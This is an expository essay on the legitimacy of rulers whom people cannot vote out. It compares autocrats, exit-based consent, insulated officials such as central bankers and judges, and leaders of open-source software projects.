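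So the better autocracies seem to be those whose leaders are less insulated from insiders, such as generals and party leaders, who can dismiss them. These leaders resemble a chief executive who answers to a board. But insiders protect their own interests first. If they use private hospitals, they may see no reason to dismiss a president who closes the public ones.

### Who comes next?

Even a country that finds an excellent ruler must eventually replace him. If it had Lee's growth rate for thirty years and then Mobutu's for thirty, it would end up about two and a half times as rich as it began. Steady growth of 2 per cent a year would have made it more than three times as rich over the same sixty years.

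Jones and Olken's results do not suggest that good autocrats reliably find good successors. Deng came to power two years after Mao's death, and only after a struggle with the successor Mao had chosen. In Botswana, by contrast, Vice-President Quett Masire took over when Khama died, and income per head grew by nearly 6 per cent a year during his seventeen years in office.

Autocrats have a reason to leave the succession unclear. Gordon Tullock, Buchanan's co-author, pointed out that once a dictator names an heir, the heir gains from the dictator's early death, and ambitious officials start to court him. But if there is no heir, everyone expects a fight for power. An ageing ruler without an heir may also act like Olson's roving bandit, taking what he can now because he won't be there to benefit from future output.

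Hereditary monarchy partly solves this. When the eldest son inherits, everybody knows in advance who will rule, and the heir is usually young enough to wait, though he is chosen regardless of his ability to govern. The political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied European monarchies between 1000 and 1800 and found that rivals were less likely to depose kings in states where the eldest son inherited.

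Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party found another solution during its seven decades in power. Each president had enormous authority for six years, in effect chose the party's next candidate, and then had to leave. Ambitious politicians could wait for their chance, since the post would soon be free again.

China adopted something similar after Mao. Its 1982 constitution limited presidents to two five-year terms, and in 2002 and 2003 Jiang Zemin handed the leadership of the party and the presidency to Hu Jintao without a violent struggle. In 2018 the legislature abolished the limit by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions. No Chinese court could overrule the change, and there was no opposition party that could campaign against it. Xi Jinping began a third term as president in 2023. Blattman and colleagues cite Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin as rulers who have systematically removed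 institutional checks.

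## Does a right to leave, or good government, make an unelected ruler legitimate?

Even if a country found another Lee Kuan Yew and he chose a capable successor, people could still ask what gave either man the right to rule them. A ruler is legitimate if he has that right, not just the power to make people obey. Some defenders of unelected rulers say that people who could leave but stay have agreed to be ruled. Others say a ruler who governs well doesn't need their agreement.

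### Does staying mean agreeing?

Plato's *Crito* contains an early version of the argument from staying. An Athenian jury has condemned Socrates to death, and his friend Crito urges him to escape from prison. Socrates imagines the laws of Athens answering that any adult Athenian who dislikes the city may take his goods and go, so anyone who stays has made an implied contract to obey. They would add that Socrates had seventy years to think about it, that nobody forced or deceived him, and that he often praised the governments of Sparta and Crete but never moved to either.

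This gives an unelected ruler less support than it seems to. In the same speech, the laws let Athenians choose between obeying the city and persuading it that it is wrong. Athens was a democracy, so Socrates could speak and vote in its assembly. His implied contract therefore depended on voice as well as exit, and a ruler who lets people leave but not argue offers only part of what Athens offered him.

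John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) contains a more exact version. Anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, whether he owns land there, takes a room for a week or merely travels on the highway. His obligation ends when he gives up what he enjoys. But only an express promise makes him a member of the society, and Locke thought such a promise normally bound a person for life.

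Tacit consent may explain why a tourist should obey the traffic laws, but it can't give a ruler unlimited power over her. Locke argued that people cannot give a ruler more power than they have over themselves, and that nobody has absolute power over his own life. He thought the first governments mostly had one ruler, whom people trusted for his honesty and prudence. Later rulers, he argued, developed interests separate from their people's, and people had to find ways to restrain them.

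Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, doubted that staying in a country shows consent. He asked whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is free to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and would drown if he left it. Staying aboard does not show that the man freely accepts the captain's authority. Hume's other objection applies to rich people too. Staying can express consent only if people think they have a choice, and most people believe they owe allegiance to the country where they were born.

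For Hume, the clearest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. An employee is in a similar position because he chose to join the company. When the 58-year-old machinist took his job at the bed factory, he knew roughly what his managers could tell him to do. But the company may since have changed its owners and its rules, and leaving could now cost him much more than it would have then. If he can't afford to leave, his staying is no better evidence that he agrees to the changes than the sleeping man's staying on the ship is evidence that he agrees to obey its captain.

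In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) treated a society's basic structure as something people "enter only by birth and exit only by death". He knew that people emigrate, but argued that the right to emigrate does not make a state's authority freely accepted in the way that liberty of conscience makes a church's. A believer who loses her faith can stop obeying her bishop without moving house, but an emigrant has to leave the society and culture in which she grew up.

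Rawls therefore thought political power needed another justification. People who exercise it should be able to offer reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. Rawls's example is Michael Servetus, a theologian burned for heresy in 1553. Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him, but nobody could reasonably expect him to accept Calvin's reasons.

A company resembles Rawls's church more than his state. The engineer can stop obeying her manager by resigning, and still keep her home, her language and her vote. The difference is smaller for a foreign engineer whose visa depends on her job. An employee who freely accepted a job also did not necessarily agree to every order that might follow. Her consent gives her a reason to do the work she agreed to, but it does not settle who should choose the chief executive.

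### Is good government enough?

Hume still believed that governments had authority. He thought consent was the best foundation for government but so rare that there had to be another, which he found in people's need for an orderly society. The poet Alexander Pope had gone further in the 1730s, writing of governments that "whate'er is best administer'd is best".

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill attacked the common claim that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He replied that the despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good, since he would need to know what was happening in every district and choose able people to run everything. Even if such a person existed, Mill thought the despot's rule would make everyone else passive. People with no influence over public affairs have little reason to think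 about them, and those who can do nothing for their country stop caring about it. Serving on a jury or in a local office, by contrast, teaches people to consider interests other than their own.

A good despot might try to avoid this by allowing a free press and local self-government. Mill expected public opinion to turn against such a despot eventually on some important question. If the despot gave way, he would be acting like a constitutional monarch; otherwise he would have to suppress his opponents or face lasting hostility.

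If having no say makes people passive, we should also worry about their having no say at work, where many adults spend most of their waking day. Mill seems to have agreed. In later editions of his *Principles of Political Economy*, he predicted that workers would increasingly own companies together and elect their managers. Still, an employee in a democracy can practise self-government outside work, which a despot's subjects cannot do.

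Mill's argument is about results, because he judged governments partly by their effect on people's characters. It would not apply to a despot whose subjects somehow stayed active and public-spirited. Mill also allowed despotism over peoples he considered unready for self-government, including Indians, whom he had helped to govern from London as an official of the East India Company. A ruler who wants to stay in power can always use this exception by deciding that his people are not ready.

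The philosopher Philip Pettit makes an objection that does not depend on results. A slave with a kindly master may never be whipped and may do much as he likes. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree, because the master dominates him even without interfering. The slave can do as he likes only while the master allows it, and he has to watch the master's moods. Similarly, the dialysis patient may get excellent treatment for years because the president is fond of her region, but she still depends on that fondness.

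Pettit does not regard all interference as domination. Robert Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, retells Pettit's example of a man who drinks too much, so he gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and says to return it only after twenty-four hours' notice. The friend's refusal to hand it over at once interferes with the man, but on his own instructions. Pettit argues that a state can interfere without dominating if its citizens share control of it equally and can contest its decisions. A kindly dictator may do exactly what people want, but they have no such control over him.

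Richard Arneson, who defends the exit argument, thinks only outcomes matter in choosing a form of government. He points out that a vote gives a person some power over other people as well as over her own life. He thinks nobody has a basic right to such power, and that we should give it to whoever would use it with the best results. Similarly, parents' authority over their children depends on whether it is good for the children. The results that count include much more than economic growth, such as how well people's rights are protected, so a rich dictatorship that jails its critics may still do badly.

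Suppose an elected government would close the patient's dialysis ward, while an unelected president would keep it open. If she would die without the ward, a say in that decision is worth little to her. Someone who insists on elections has to explain why other people's claim to a vote should outweigh her claim to live.

Pettit could object that the president might change his mind, but Arneson can include that risk in the calculation. If the president has a 1 per cent chance of closing the ward each year and an elected parliament has a 5 per cent chance, the patient is safer under the president. Pettit's remaining objection is that her safety is a favour from the president. I find it hard to say how much that should count against a life. The two views seem to differ most sharply in this case.

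They differ less in practice. Arneson has no reason to support a dictator unless people can tell in advance that he will govern better than an elected government. Autocracies have both the best and the worst growth records, and a bad autocrat is hard to remove, so someone who cares only about outcomes may still want elections almost everywhere.

### Can cheap exit end domination?

Taylor accepts Pettit's account of domination but thinks republicans rely too much on voice to prevent it. Suppose the drinker could choose among many firms that look after keys, and switch whenever one was careless. He would hardly need to complain, because firms that ignored their customers' wishes would lose business. Adam Smith argued similarly in the eighteenth century that a tradesman with a thousand customers owes something to them all but does not absolutely depend on any one of them.

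Marriage is Taylor's most convincing case. A vote would do little for a wife whose husband bullies her, since two people who disagree will tie. An official with the power to enforce fair decisions inside the home might dominate them both. The right to divorce lets her leave and gives her husband a reason to listen if she stays.

There is good evidence that a right to leave can protect people. From the late 1960s, many American states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's agreement. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers compared states that changed their laws at different times and found that domestic violence fell by about 30 per cent after the change, and suicide among women by 8 to 16 per cent.

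But the legal right to leave can also hurt people who cannot afford to use it. Taylor notes in *Republicanism and Markets* that a husband can threaten to walk out on a wife who has no income. Suppose, for example, that a couple have 100 to share if they cooperate and, as in Gehlbach's model, split the gain from cooperating equally.

| Situation | If cooperation breaks down: husband, wife | If they cooperate: husband, wife |
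|---|---|---|
| Neither can divorce | 40, 10 | 65, 35 |
| Either can divorce, and he keeps his income | 60, 10 | 75, 25 |
| Either can divorce, and a court divides income and property | 35, 35 | 50, 50 |

In this example, the right to divorce by itself reduces the wife's share from 35 to 25, because only her husband's threat to leave becomes stronger. Her share rises to 50 if she can also afford to leave. Taylor therefore wants governments to help people leave, for example by funding women's shelters and job training, enforcing a fair division of property, and perhaps paying a basic income.

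Taylor proposes similar help for employees, including grants to move to places with more jobs. He also wants stricter competition law. Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe once agreed not to recruit one another's employees, which made it harder for even well-paid engineers to threaten to leave. He prefers these measures to unions, works councils and detailed labour regulation because he thinks the people who run those may abuse their power.

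Taylor's proposal to extend at-will employment is less persuasive. An employer who can dismiss a worker for almost any reason looks a lot like Pettit's master unless the worker can easily find another good job, and González-Ricoy argues that leaving a job will always involve some loss or difficulty. Taylor's policies also need officials with discretion, such as competition authorities who choose which companies to prosecute. He admits this, and expects republicans to disagree about whether private or public power is the greater danger.

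Taylor thinks exit can also restrain towns, especially if they lose tax revenue when residents go. People could escape a corrupt council or a racist police force, though he acknowledges this is much easier for the well-off. He does not extend the argument very far to countries. Only large companies and a global elite can easily escape an abusive national government, so he regards voice as extremely important there. His theory therefore gives little support to an unelected president.

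The philosopher Niko Kolodny gives a reason to doubt that easy exit is always enough, even in a town or a company. His 2023 book *The Pecking Order* argues that much of what people object to in being under someone's power is inferiority, a lower place in a social hierarchy. Inferiority is less objectionable if people can escape it, if there are limits on what the superior can demand, or if both people have equal standing in some higher body. The engineer takes orders from the chief executive, but mainly about her work, and each of them has one vote in the state that regulates the company.

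In an imaginary town, members of one caste must step off the pavement to let members of another pass. A cheap hourly bus goes to a town without castes. The bus improves the lower caste's position, but those who stay are still inferiors, and only lower-caste people have to move to become equals. It would be odd to describe the drinker's relationship with the firm that keeps his key in this way.

Employment falls somewhere between these examples, since most employees who leave one boss end up under another. On Kolodny's view, whether that is objectionable depends partly on how limited the new boss's power is. Being able to leave easily might make it acceptable for a manager to set an engineer's schedule, but not to tell her how to worship.

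### What makes a right to leave real?

Most people accept that churches may have leaders whom ordinary members do not elect. Lay Catholics do not vote for the pope, but they can leave the Church if they object. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues more broadly that if people are free to leave a group, the state should let it live by its own rules, even illiberal ones. Such a group might give women no authority, arrange its members' marriages or refuse to send its children to ordinary schools.

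Kukathas thinks leavers need a wider society that is open to them, but he does not require that they lose little by leaving. Having a lot to lose does not by itself make someone unfree to go. A company that promises an engineer valuable shares gives her more to lose by resigning, but she is still free to resign. Kukathas also worries that a state with the power to correct the internal life of every religious group might be more dangerous than any of the groups, and harder to escape.

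In a 2002 article, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied that the people who most need to leave such groups, often women and the young, are the least able to. In some groups girls get less schooling than boys, marry early and learn to think of themselves mainly as wives and mothers. A woman who cannot credibly threaten to leave also has less influence if she stays. Many women don't want to leave, because they value their religion or culture and want fairer treatment within it. Okin thought it wrong to make them choose between that religion or culture and fairer treatment.

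Okin's reply seems right about the limits of the comparison with the engineer. The company made staying more attractive by offering the engineer something extra, whereas a group that keeps a girl out of school makes leaving harder by denying her an education she would need anywhere else.

Another political theorist, Brian Barry, grouped the losses people suffer when they leave a group by what a state can and should do about them. A state cannot prevent some losses, such as a former Catholic's loss of the sacraments. It should not prevent others, because they come from people using their own freedom, as when old friends stop visiting. But it can and should stop people from doing harm they have no right to do. For example, an employer who belongs to a church should not be able to dismiss an employee for leaving that church.

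Some costs of leaving are hard to classify. Hutterite colonies are Christian farming communities whose members hold property in common. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court refused to give a share of a Manitoba colony's property to men it had expelled after they joined another church. The men had helped build up that property, but the court held that they had agreed to the colony's rules. The colony was keeping property that its members had pooled, yet the prospect of starting again with nothing could keep many unhappy members from leaving.

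The debate between Kukathas and Okin suggests four conditions for a real right to leave.

| Condition | Member of a religious group | Employee | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of alternatives | Schooling and contact with outsiders | Information about other jobs and pay | Uncensored news from abroad |
| Means to leave | Money and skills to live outside | Savings or a basic income | Travel money and a passport |
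| Somewhere to go | A society that accepts newcomers | An employer who offers better treatment | A country that will admit her |
| No penalty for going | No threats or loss of her children | No blacklist or non-compete clause | No confiscation or reprisals against relatives |

Respect for a group's independence most often conflicts with its members' freedom to leave over what members learn. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents in Wisconsin take their children out of school after the eighth grade, usually at about fourteen. Taylor would let religious groups keep their freedom of association but require some civic education, so that girls learn about their rights and about life outside the group.

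Citizens who want to leave their state often have nowhere to go. Tan (1998), in *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, calls a right to emigrate without a matching right to immigrate "a facile right". The philosopher Sharp argues that the case for a right to emigrate also supports some kind of right to immigrate. Sharp also distinguishes leaving a state's territory from leaving a social group or giving up citizenship. An emigrant can keep her friends and her passport, and so have somewhere to return to if the new country treats her badly.

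A state can secure these conditions for members of a religious group by funding schools and punishing threats against people who leave. A ruler above the law would have to secure them against his own interference, so his subjects' right to leave would last only as long as he allowed it.

Young children cannot use a right to leave, even when all four conditions hold for adults. Taylor concedes that they must rely on their parents' conscience and, in cases of neglect or violence, on the state. Most citizens first live under their government as children, and the laws in *Crito* offered Athenians the choice to leave only once they had come of age. By the time citizens reach that age, a ruler who controls the schools has had years to influence what they know about other countries and whether they want to go.

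## Why do democracies insulate some officials, and within what limits?

Democracies also give power to people whom voters cannot remove. An American federal judge usually serves for life and can strike down a law that most voters want. A central bank can raise interest rates a month before an election, and a homeowner whose mortgage payments go up has no vote on who runs the central bank. She can't escape its decisions without leaving the country, so the exit argument does not explain why most people accept its power.

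### A dictator for six months

The Roman Republic went further. Two consuls, elected for a year, normally shared the highest office, and each could block the other. When they could not deal with a problem, one of them, usually at the Senate's request, named a dictator who outranked them both. According to University of Michigan Press' *The role and development of the Roman dictatorship over three centuries*, the Romans filled the office at least 85 times. In the best-known story, Cincinnatus left his farm, rescued a trapped army and went home after about two weeks. But some dictators only had to hold elections while the consuls were away, or hammer a ceremonial nail into a temple wall.

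On the traditional view, which Easton summarises in a thesis on the early Roman Republic, a dictator had unrestricted power for up to six months. Historians disagree about how strict the time limit was and whether other officials could still veto his actions. But he could not appoint himself, and he was supposed to resign once he finished his assigned task.

Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC, after nobody had used it for 120 years. He had just won a civil war, and his army controlled Rome. An assembly passed a law making him dictator with no end date and approving the killings of his enemies. His task was to write laws and restore the republic, which could cover almost anything. Sulla eventually resigned, but he had shown what a general could do with the office. Julius Caesar held it for eleven days in 49 BC, then for about a year. He received it for ten years in 46 BC, and for life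 early in 44 BC. Senators murdered him within weeks. Rome abolished the dictatorship that year, and Augustus later ruled alone without the title.

### Emergency rule in modern democracies

In *Constitutional Dictatorship*, Rossiter (1948) argued that modern democracies need something like a dictatorship when their survival is at stake. He studied emergencies in Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and set out eleven conditions for emergency rule.

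Three of the conditions concern how an emergency dictatorship begins. It must be necessary to preserve the state and its constitution, someone other than the future dictator must decide to start it, and there must be a plan for ending it. While it lasts, the government should obey the law, change no more than the crisis requires, make nothing permanent, and include representatives of every group that supports the constitution. Afterwards, those who used the powers must answer for what they did. The dictatorship must not outlast the crisis, someone other than the dictator must decide when it is over, and the country should return as nearly as possible to its earlier form of government.

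Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 shows why it matters who can end an emergency. Article 48 let the president suspend basic rights, and parliament could cancel his measures, but he could also dissolve parliament. In February 1933, at Hitler's urging, President Hindenburg used Article 48 to suspend freedom of speech and assembly, and the decree stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell.

Breaking the conditions does not always end in tyranny. In 1861 President Lincoln, on his own authority, let the army hold people without trial, and he ignored the chief justice's ruling that he had no such power. He still faced an election in 1864. Rossiter warned, though, that every constitutional government that used emergency powers came out of the crisis permanently more powerful. In his introduction to the 2002 edition of Rossiter's book, William Quirk adds that a government cannot meet most of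 the conditions in an emergency with no foreseeable end, such as the war on terrorism.

### When the wish for re-election makes decisions worse

An emergency may justify six months of one-person rule, but it doesn't explain why judges serve for life. Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* (2004) offers an explanation that applies in ordinary times.

Suppose an official must decide whether a small dialysis ward should stay open. Most residents want to keep it, but they have not seen the data on how its patients do. The official has. Later, there will be another decision of this kind. The model has two main quantities:

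- p is the probability that the popular choice is the right one. It is at least a half, and lower for technical questions.
- π is the probability that the official wants what the public would want if it knew the facts.

Each right decision is worth 1 to residents. If they decide both questions themselves, they always make the popular choice and can expect 2p. An official whom nobody can remove follows her own preferences both times, so residents can expect 2π.

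An elected official also wants another term. If she wants it more than she wants her way on the ward, she keeps the ward open whatever the data show. Maskin and Tirole call this pandering. Once re-elected, she faces no further election and does what she prefers. The public can expect p + π, which is always halfway between the other two results and so never the best.

This assumes that voters learn nothing about the first decision before they vote. If they might find out whether it was right, even an official who disagrees with the public has a reason to decide correctly. If she values another term twice as much as getting her way now, a better than even chance that voters will find out is enough to make her decide correctly, and the public can then expect 1 + π.

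This example uses invented numbers and the formulas in Maskin (2010), in *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?*, and the original article. The elected official in the example wants another term more than she wants the policy she prefers.

| Situation | Public decides | Official nobody can remove | Elected official, results known late | Elected official, results known soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
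| Technical question (p = 0.6, π = 0.7) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Familiar question (p = 0.8, π = 0.7) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Technical question, less trustworthy official (p = 0.6, π = 0.5) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The insulated official does best only when the question is technical, her preferences are likely to match the public's, and the results come only after the election. If results come sooner, an election is better in all three situations.

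Elections can also help when an official cares more about the decision than about keeping her job. She then does what she prefers, and voters treat an unpopular choice as a sign that her preferences differ from theirs. In the first situation, replacing such officials raises the expected result from 1.4 to 1.44. Maskin and Tirole infer that elected officials should make the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, because an official is likely to care more about these than about re-election. A referendum may be better still for some of these decisions.

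They also think a politician has less reason than a judge to study the ward's data, because the effort is wasted if she intends to follow the opinion polls anyway. But they think an unelected official should have less discretion than an elected one. Voters can use a politician's decisions to judge whether to keep her, but they can't remove a judge whose bad decisions reveal her preferences.

Another option is to let a politician make the decision and insulate the person who checks it. An independent auditor could publish the ward's death rates before the election. In the model, this makes voters more likely to learn the truth in time, and an auditor who does not need votes has no reason to flatter them.

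Elected and appointed officials behave differently. Maskin and Tirole cite research by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, who found that households pay less for electricity in American states that elect their regulators. These regulators could be pandering, if low prices leave too little money for maintenance, or they may be doing what the public rightly wants. One would have to know the right price to tell which is true.

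The model also supports insulating judges when a popular measure could do serious harm to a minority, but judges may be less willing to protect minorities than it assumes. During the Second World War, President Roosevelt ordered the removal and internment of about 70,000 American citizens of Japanese ancestry. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the order that forced them from their homes. Life tenure left the justices free to protect the minority, but most of them did not want to.

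### Do independent central banks keep prices stable?

Setting interest rates fits the case for insulation fairly well. The decision is technical, and a change in rates can take a year or two to affect prices. A cut just before an election may please borrowers at once and cause inflation only after the vote.

Economists usually give another reason, which Kenneth Rogoff developed in 1985. If a government promises low inflation and workers believe it, they accept modest pay rises. The government can then create a little more employment by letting prices rise faster than it promised. Workers learn to expect this and ask for larger rises, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does makes the promise believable, much as Parliament's veto made the English Crown's promises to repay its debts believable. Rogoff's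 reason for appointing her is that her preferences differ from the public's, which is a drawback of insulation in Maskin and Tirole's model.

In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared sixteen rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged inflation of about 3 per cent a year. Italy, New Zealand and Spain, whose central banks were much less independent, averaged more than 7 per cent. Independence made no visible difference to growth or unemployment.

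But Germans also remembered the hyperinflation of 1923. A public that hates inflation may set up an independent bank and also punish any politician who lets prices rise, so inflation could be low even without the bank's independence. Adam Posen argued that a strong financial industry opposed to inflation produces both the independence and the low inflation. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained almost none of the variation in inflation once they allowed for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that inflation in poorer countries was related to how often governments replaced the head of the central bank, not to how independent the law made the bank. But inflation could also be the cause of that turnover, since high inflation gets central bankers dismissed.

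Studies of political pressure come closer to showing cause and effect. Thomas Drechsel collected records of contacts between American presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and used President Nixon's campaign for lower interest rates before the 1972 election to identify the effects of pressure. He found that pressure raised prices for years without raising output. In Turkey, President Erdoğan dismissed the head of the central bank in March 2021, two days after the bank raised rates. The new head cut rates from 19 to 14 per cent by the end of the year, although inflation was rising. Inflation passed 80 per cent in 2022. Energy prices pushed up inflation almost everywhere that year, but rarely to that level. There is good evidence that giving politicians control of interest rates can do harm, but much weaker evidence that a law declaring the bank independent is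 enough to prevent it.

### Who can dismiss a Federal Reserve governor?

The seven governors of the Federal Reserve serve terms of up to fourteen years, and the president may dismiss them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over statements on mortgage documents from before she joined the board. Cook denies fraud and argues that Trump wants to force the Federal Reserve to cut rates.

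On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Cook could stay while her lawsuit continued. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, a law firm's summary, explains that "cause" must mean unfitness for the post, not just a president's wish for someone more agreeable. The president must also explain his evidence and give the governor a chance to respond by a stated deadline. The Court did not decide whether the accusations against Cook would be sufficient cause.

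The same day, the Court ruled by six votes to three that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission for any reason, overruling a 1935 precedent. The majority held that the constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use it must answer to him. This argument has some democratic appeal, because voters can hardly blame a president for an agency he does not control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will.

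The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because the first national banks, founded in 1791 and 1816, had also been independent of the president. The dissenting judges asked why only monetary policy should get this treatment. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, notes that the Court left open how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while its governors are protected. This matters because the Federal Reserve also supervises banks, work that looks much like what other agencies do.

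Trump then tried again to dismiss Cook, setting up a three-member committee to hear the accusations against her. Its members were his chief economic adviser and two other people he had chosen for senior posts. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook's lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made. The White House has set the hearing for 14 December 2026, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). The committee can only make a recommendation, so Trump chose the panel and will also make the final decision, though the Court held that judges may review that decision.

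### How much less democracy?

The economist Garett Jones thinks democracies should insulate more officials. In *10% Less Democracy* (2020), he accepts that elections help prevent famine and mass killing, but argues that a country can get these benefits without making every official face the voters so often. He would lengthen politicians' terms, have more judges and regulators appointed instead of elected, and give people who lend to the government a formal voice in its decisions.

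Part of his evidence is that American senators, who serve six-year terms, vote for freer trade more often in the first four years than in the last two. He also cites a study by Alexander Whalley, who found that Californian cities with appointed treasurers paid 13 to 23 per cent less to borrow than they would have with elected ones. The treasurers are the better example, because hardly anyone wants a city to pay more interest than it has to. Freer trade may make the country richer, but a machinist whose factory would close could fairly say that a senator who votes to protect him before an election is representing him properly.

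Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets stricter conditions in *Unelected Power* (2018). He would insulate an agency only if the legislature can state a clear goal, the public's preferences about it are fairly stable, and there is good reason to expect the agency's methods to work. The agency should not make big choices about values or who gains and who loses. Tucker doesn't think expertise alone justifies insulation, because a minister can take expert advice in public and still make the decision. He sees insulation as a way to keep promises that elected politicians find hard to keep when breaking them would help win the next election.

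In 1997 Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, suggested that an independent body might also design taxes. Jones's reasoning partly supports this, since tax law is complicated and its effects are slow. By Tucker's test, the body could work out how to collect a given amount with the least waste, but elected politicians would have to decide how much rich and poor people should pay. Tucker seems right, because no later evidence could show that an unelected official had chosen the correct share for the poor to pay. The case for insulating technical decisions therefore does not apply to that choice.

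### What keeps an insulated official within bounds?

Similar limits recur in Rome, in Rossiter's conditions and in Tucker's.

| Limit | Roman dictator | Federal Reserve governor | American federal judge | Caesar in 44 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Named at appointment | Employment, prices, bank supervision | Cases other people bring | None |
| Fixed term | Six months at most | Up to 14 years | None | Life |
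| Appointment by others | A consul | President and Senate | President and Senate | A Senate he dominated |
| Published reasons | Not required | Minutes and testimony | Written opinions | Not required |
| Mandate others can change | Disputed | By Congress | By Congress or constitutional amendment | In practice, no |

A strict limit on an official's power can partly make up for the lack of another. A federal judge has no fixed term, but she has to wait for somebody to bring a case and explain her decision in writing. A Roman dictator didn't have to explain his decisions to anyone, but he could hold office only for a short time.

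Published reasons help voters and legislators judge a decision before its full effects appear. In *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, a later model of public spending, Maskin and Tirole found that elected officials may overspend to please interest groups when voters cannot see the effect on the deficit. Elections can make officials more careful if voters can see the deficit and are unsure how much an official likes to spend.

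The narrow tasks given to insulated officials tend to grow. After the financial crisis of 2008, and again in 2020, the Federal Reserve bought trillions of dollars of bonds to support the economy. This also raised the price of shares and houses, which helped people who already owned them. Congress had not told the Fed to favour homeowners, but the Fed's powers were broad enough to have that effect.

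Voters keep some indirect control over an independent agency if the legislature can change its mandate. New Zealand's parliament told its central bank in 2018 to support employment as well as stable prices, then removed the employment goal after a change of government in 2023. The bank kept setting interest rates without asking ministers, but elections had twice changed its goals.

In the United States, Congress may now find it harder to take back powers from agencies that have lost their independence. It gave them broad powers on the understanding that no president would control them. The Congressional Research Service reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch expects a president would veto an attempt to take those powers back, so Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to override it.

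## What happens in organisations whose leaders cannot be voted out?

Private organisations can also have leaders whom the people under them cannot remove. The founder of a software project may be able to accept or reject any change to the program, and the founder of a listed company may hold most of its votes. How much power this gives founders depends partly on who can leave and what those who leave can take with them.

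### Leaving with a copy of everything

An engineer who leaves the bed factory can't take the factory with her, but a programmer who leaves an open-source project can take a complete copy of the code. The program's licence lets her use it to start a rival project, called a fork.

In *Social and Political Infrastructure*, the programmer Karl Fogel argues that open-source projects have no true dictators because anyone can copy a project and develop the copy separately, which is called forking. He compares their leaders to a ruler whose subjects could copy her territory and move to the copy. She would give way on important questions before many of them left. Fogel thinks this is why forks are very rare, although the possibility of one affects how people run almost every project.

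In *Homesteading the Noosphere*, Raymond (1998) explains more fully why a benevolent dictator behaves well. Many contributors work without pay and want recognition from other programmers. The leader cannot force them to stay, so he has to offer them something. By custom he credits their work, consults the main developers on big decisions and rarely overrules whoever maintains a particular part of the program. Programmers also disapprove of forks, because they divide a program's developers and usually only one version survives. Companies now pay many of the people who work on large projects, and those companies may care less about credit than about whether the program works.

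Forks do sometimes replace the original project. In 1997 programmers frustrated with the slow development of GCC, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run, started a fork called EGCS. Two years later it became the official GCC.

Suppose 100 people work on a program, and each values a version of it by the number of people working on it. The leader makes a decision that lowers the program's value to each of them by 20, to 80. If ten people left to develop their own copy, or fork, it would be worth only 10 to them, so nobody wants to be one of the first ten. But if 41 left, the fork would be worth 41 to its members and the original only 39 to those who stayed, and everyone else would have a reason to follow. The leader is safe while contributors expect few others to leave, but could lose all of them soon after that expectation changes.

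The Linux developer Theodore Ts'o warned in *On the benevolent dictator model* (2007) against using software projects run by a benevolent dictator to judge dictatorship or democracy in general, because nobody has to stay in a software project or has a human right to belong to one. *Governance without rules* similarly argues that programmers can accept an efficient dictator if they can move their work elsewhere, but that a forum needs fair and open procedures, even slow ones, if it is the only place where a technical standard can be developed.

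### How did Python replace its dictator?

Guido van Rossum gave up his position as Python's "benevolent dictator for life" in July 2018, though nobody had forked the language or voted against him. He had just approved a small addition to it after months of bitter argument, and he wrote that he never again wanted to fight so hard for a proposal and find that so many people despised his decisions. He declined to name a successor and left the core developers, who have permission to change Python's code, to choose a new system of governance.

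Python's core developers considered seven proposals, one of which would have given them another single leader. In December 2018 they chose a council of five, which they elect after each major release. They can remove a council member by a two-thirds vote, and no more than two members may work for the same employer. Van Rossum won a seat on the first council and withdrew from the next election.

This succession was unusually easy because programs written in Python kept running during the almost seven months the language had no leader. If a president resigned without a successor, someone would still have to take command of the army immediately. Python's new system is also only partly democratic. The millions of people who use the language have no vote, though they can still copy it.

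### What can't people copy?

WordPress, which runs more than 40 per cent of all websites, began in 2003 as a fork of another blogging program. In September 2024 one of its founders, Matt Mullenweg, publicly attacked WP Engine, a company that hosts WordPress sites. He said it contributed too little to the project and misled customers by the way it used the WordPress name. Mullenweg also runs Automattic, which competes with WP Engine. Automattic demanded 8 per cent of WP Engine's revenue, in money or staff time, for the use of the WordPress trademark, and WP Engine refused.

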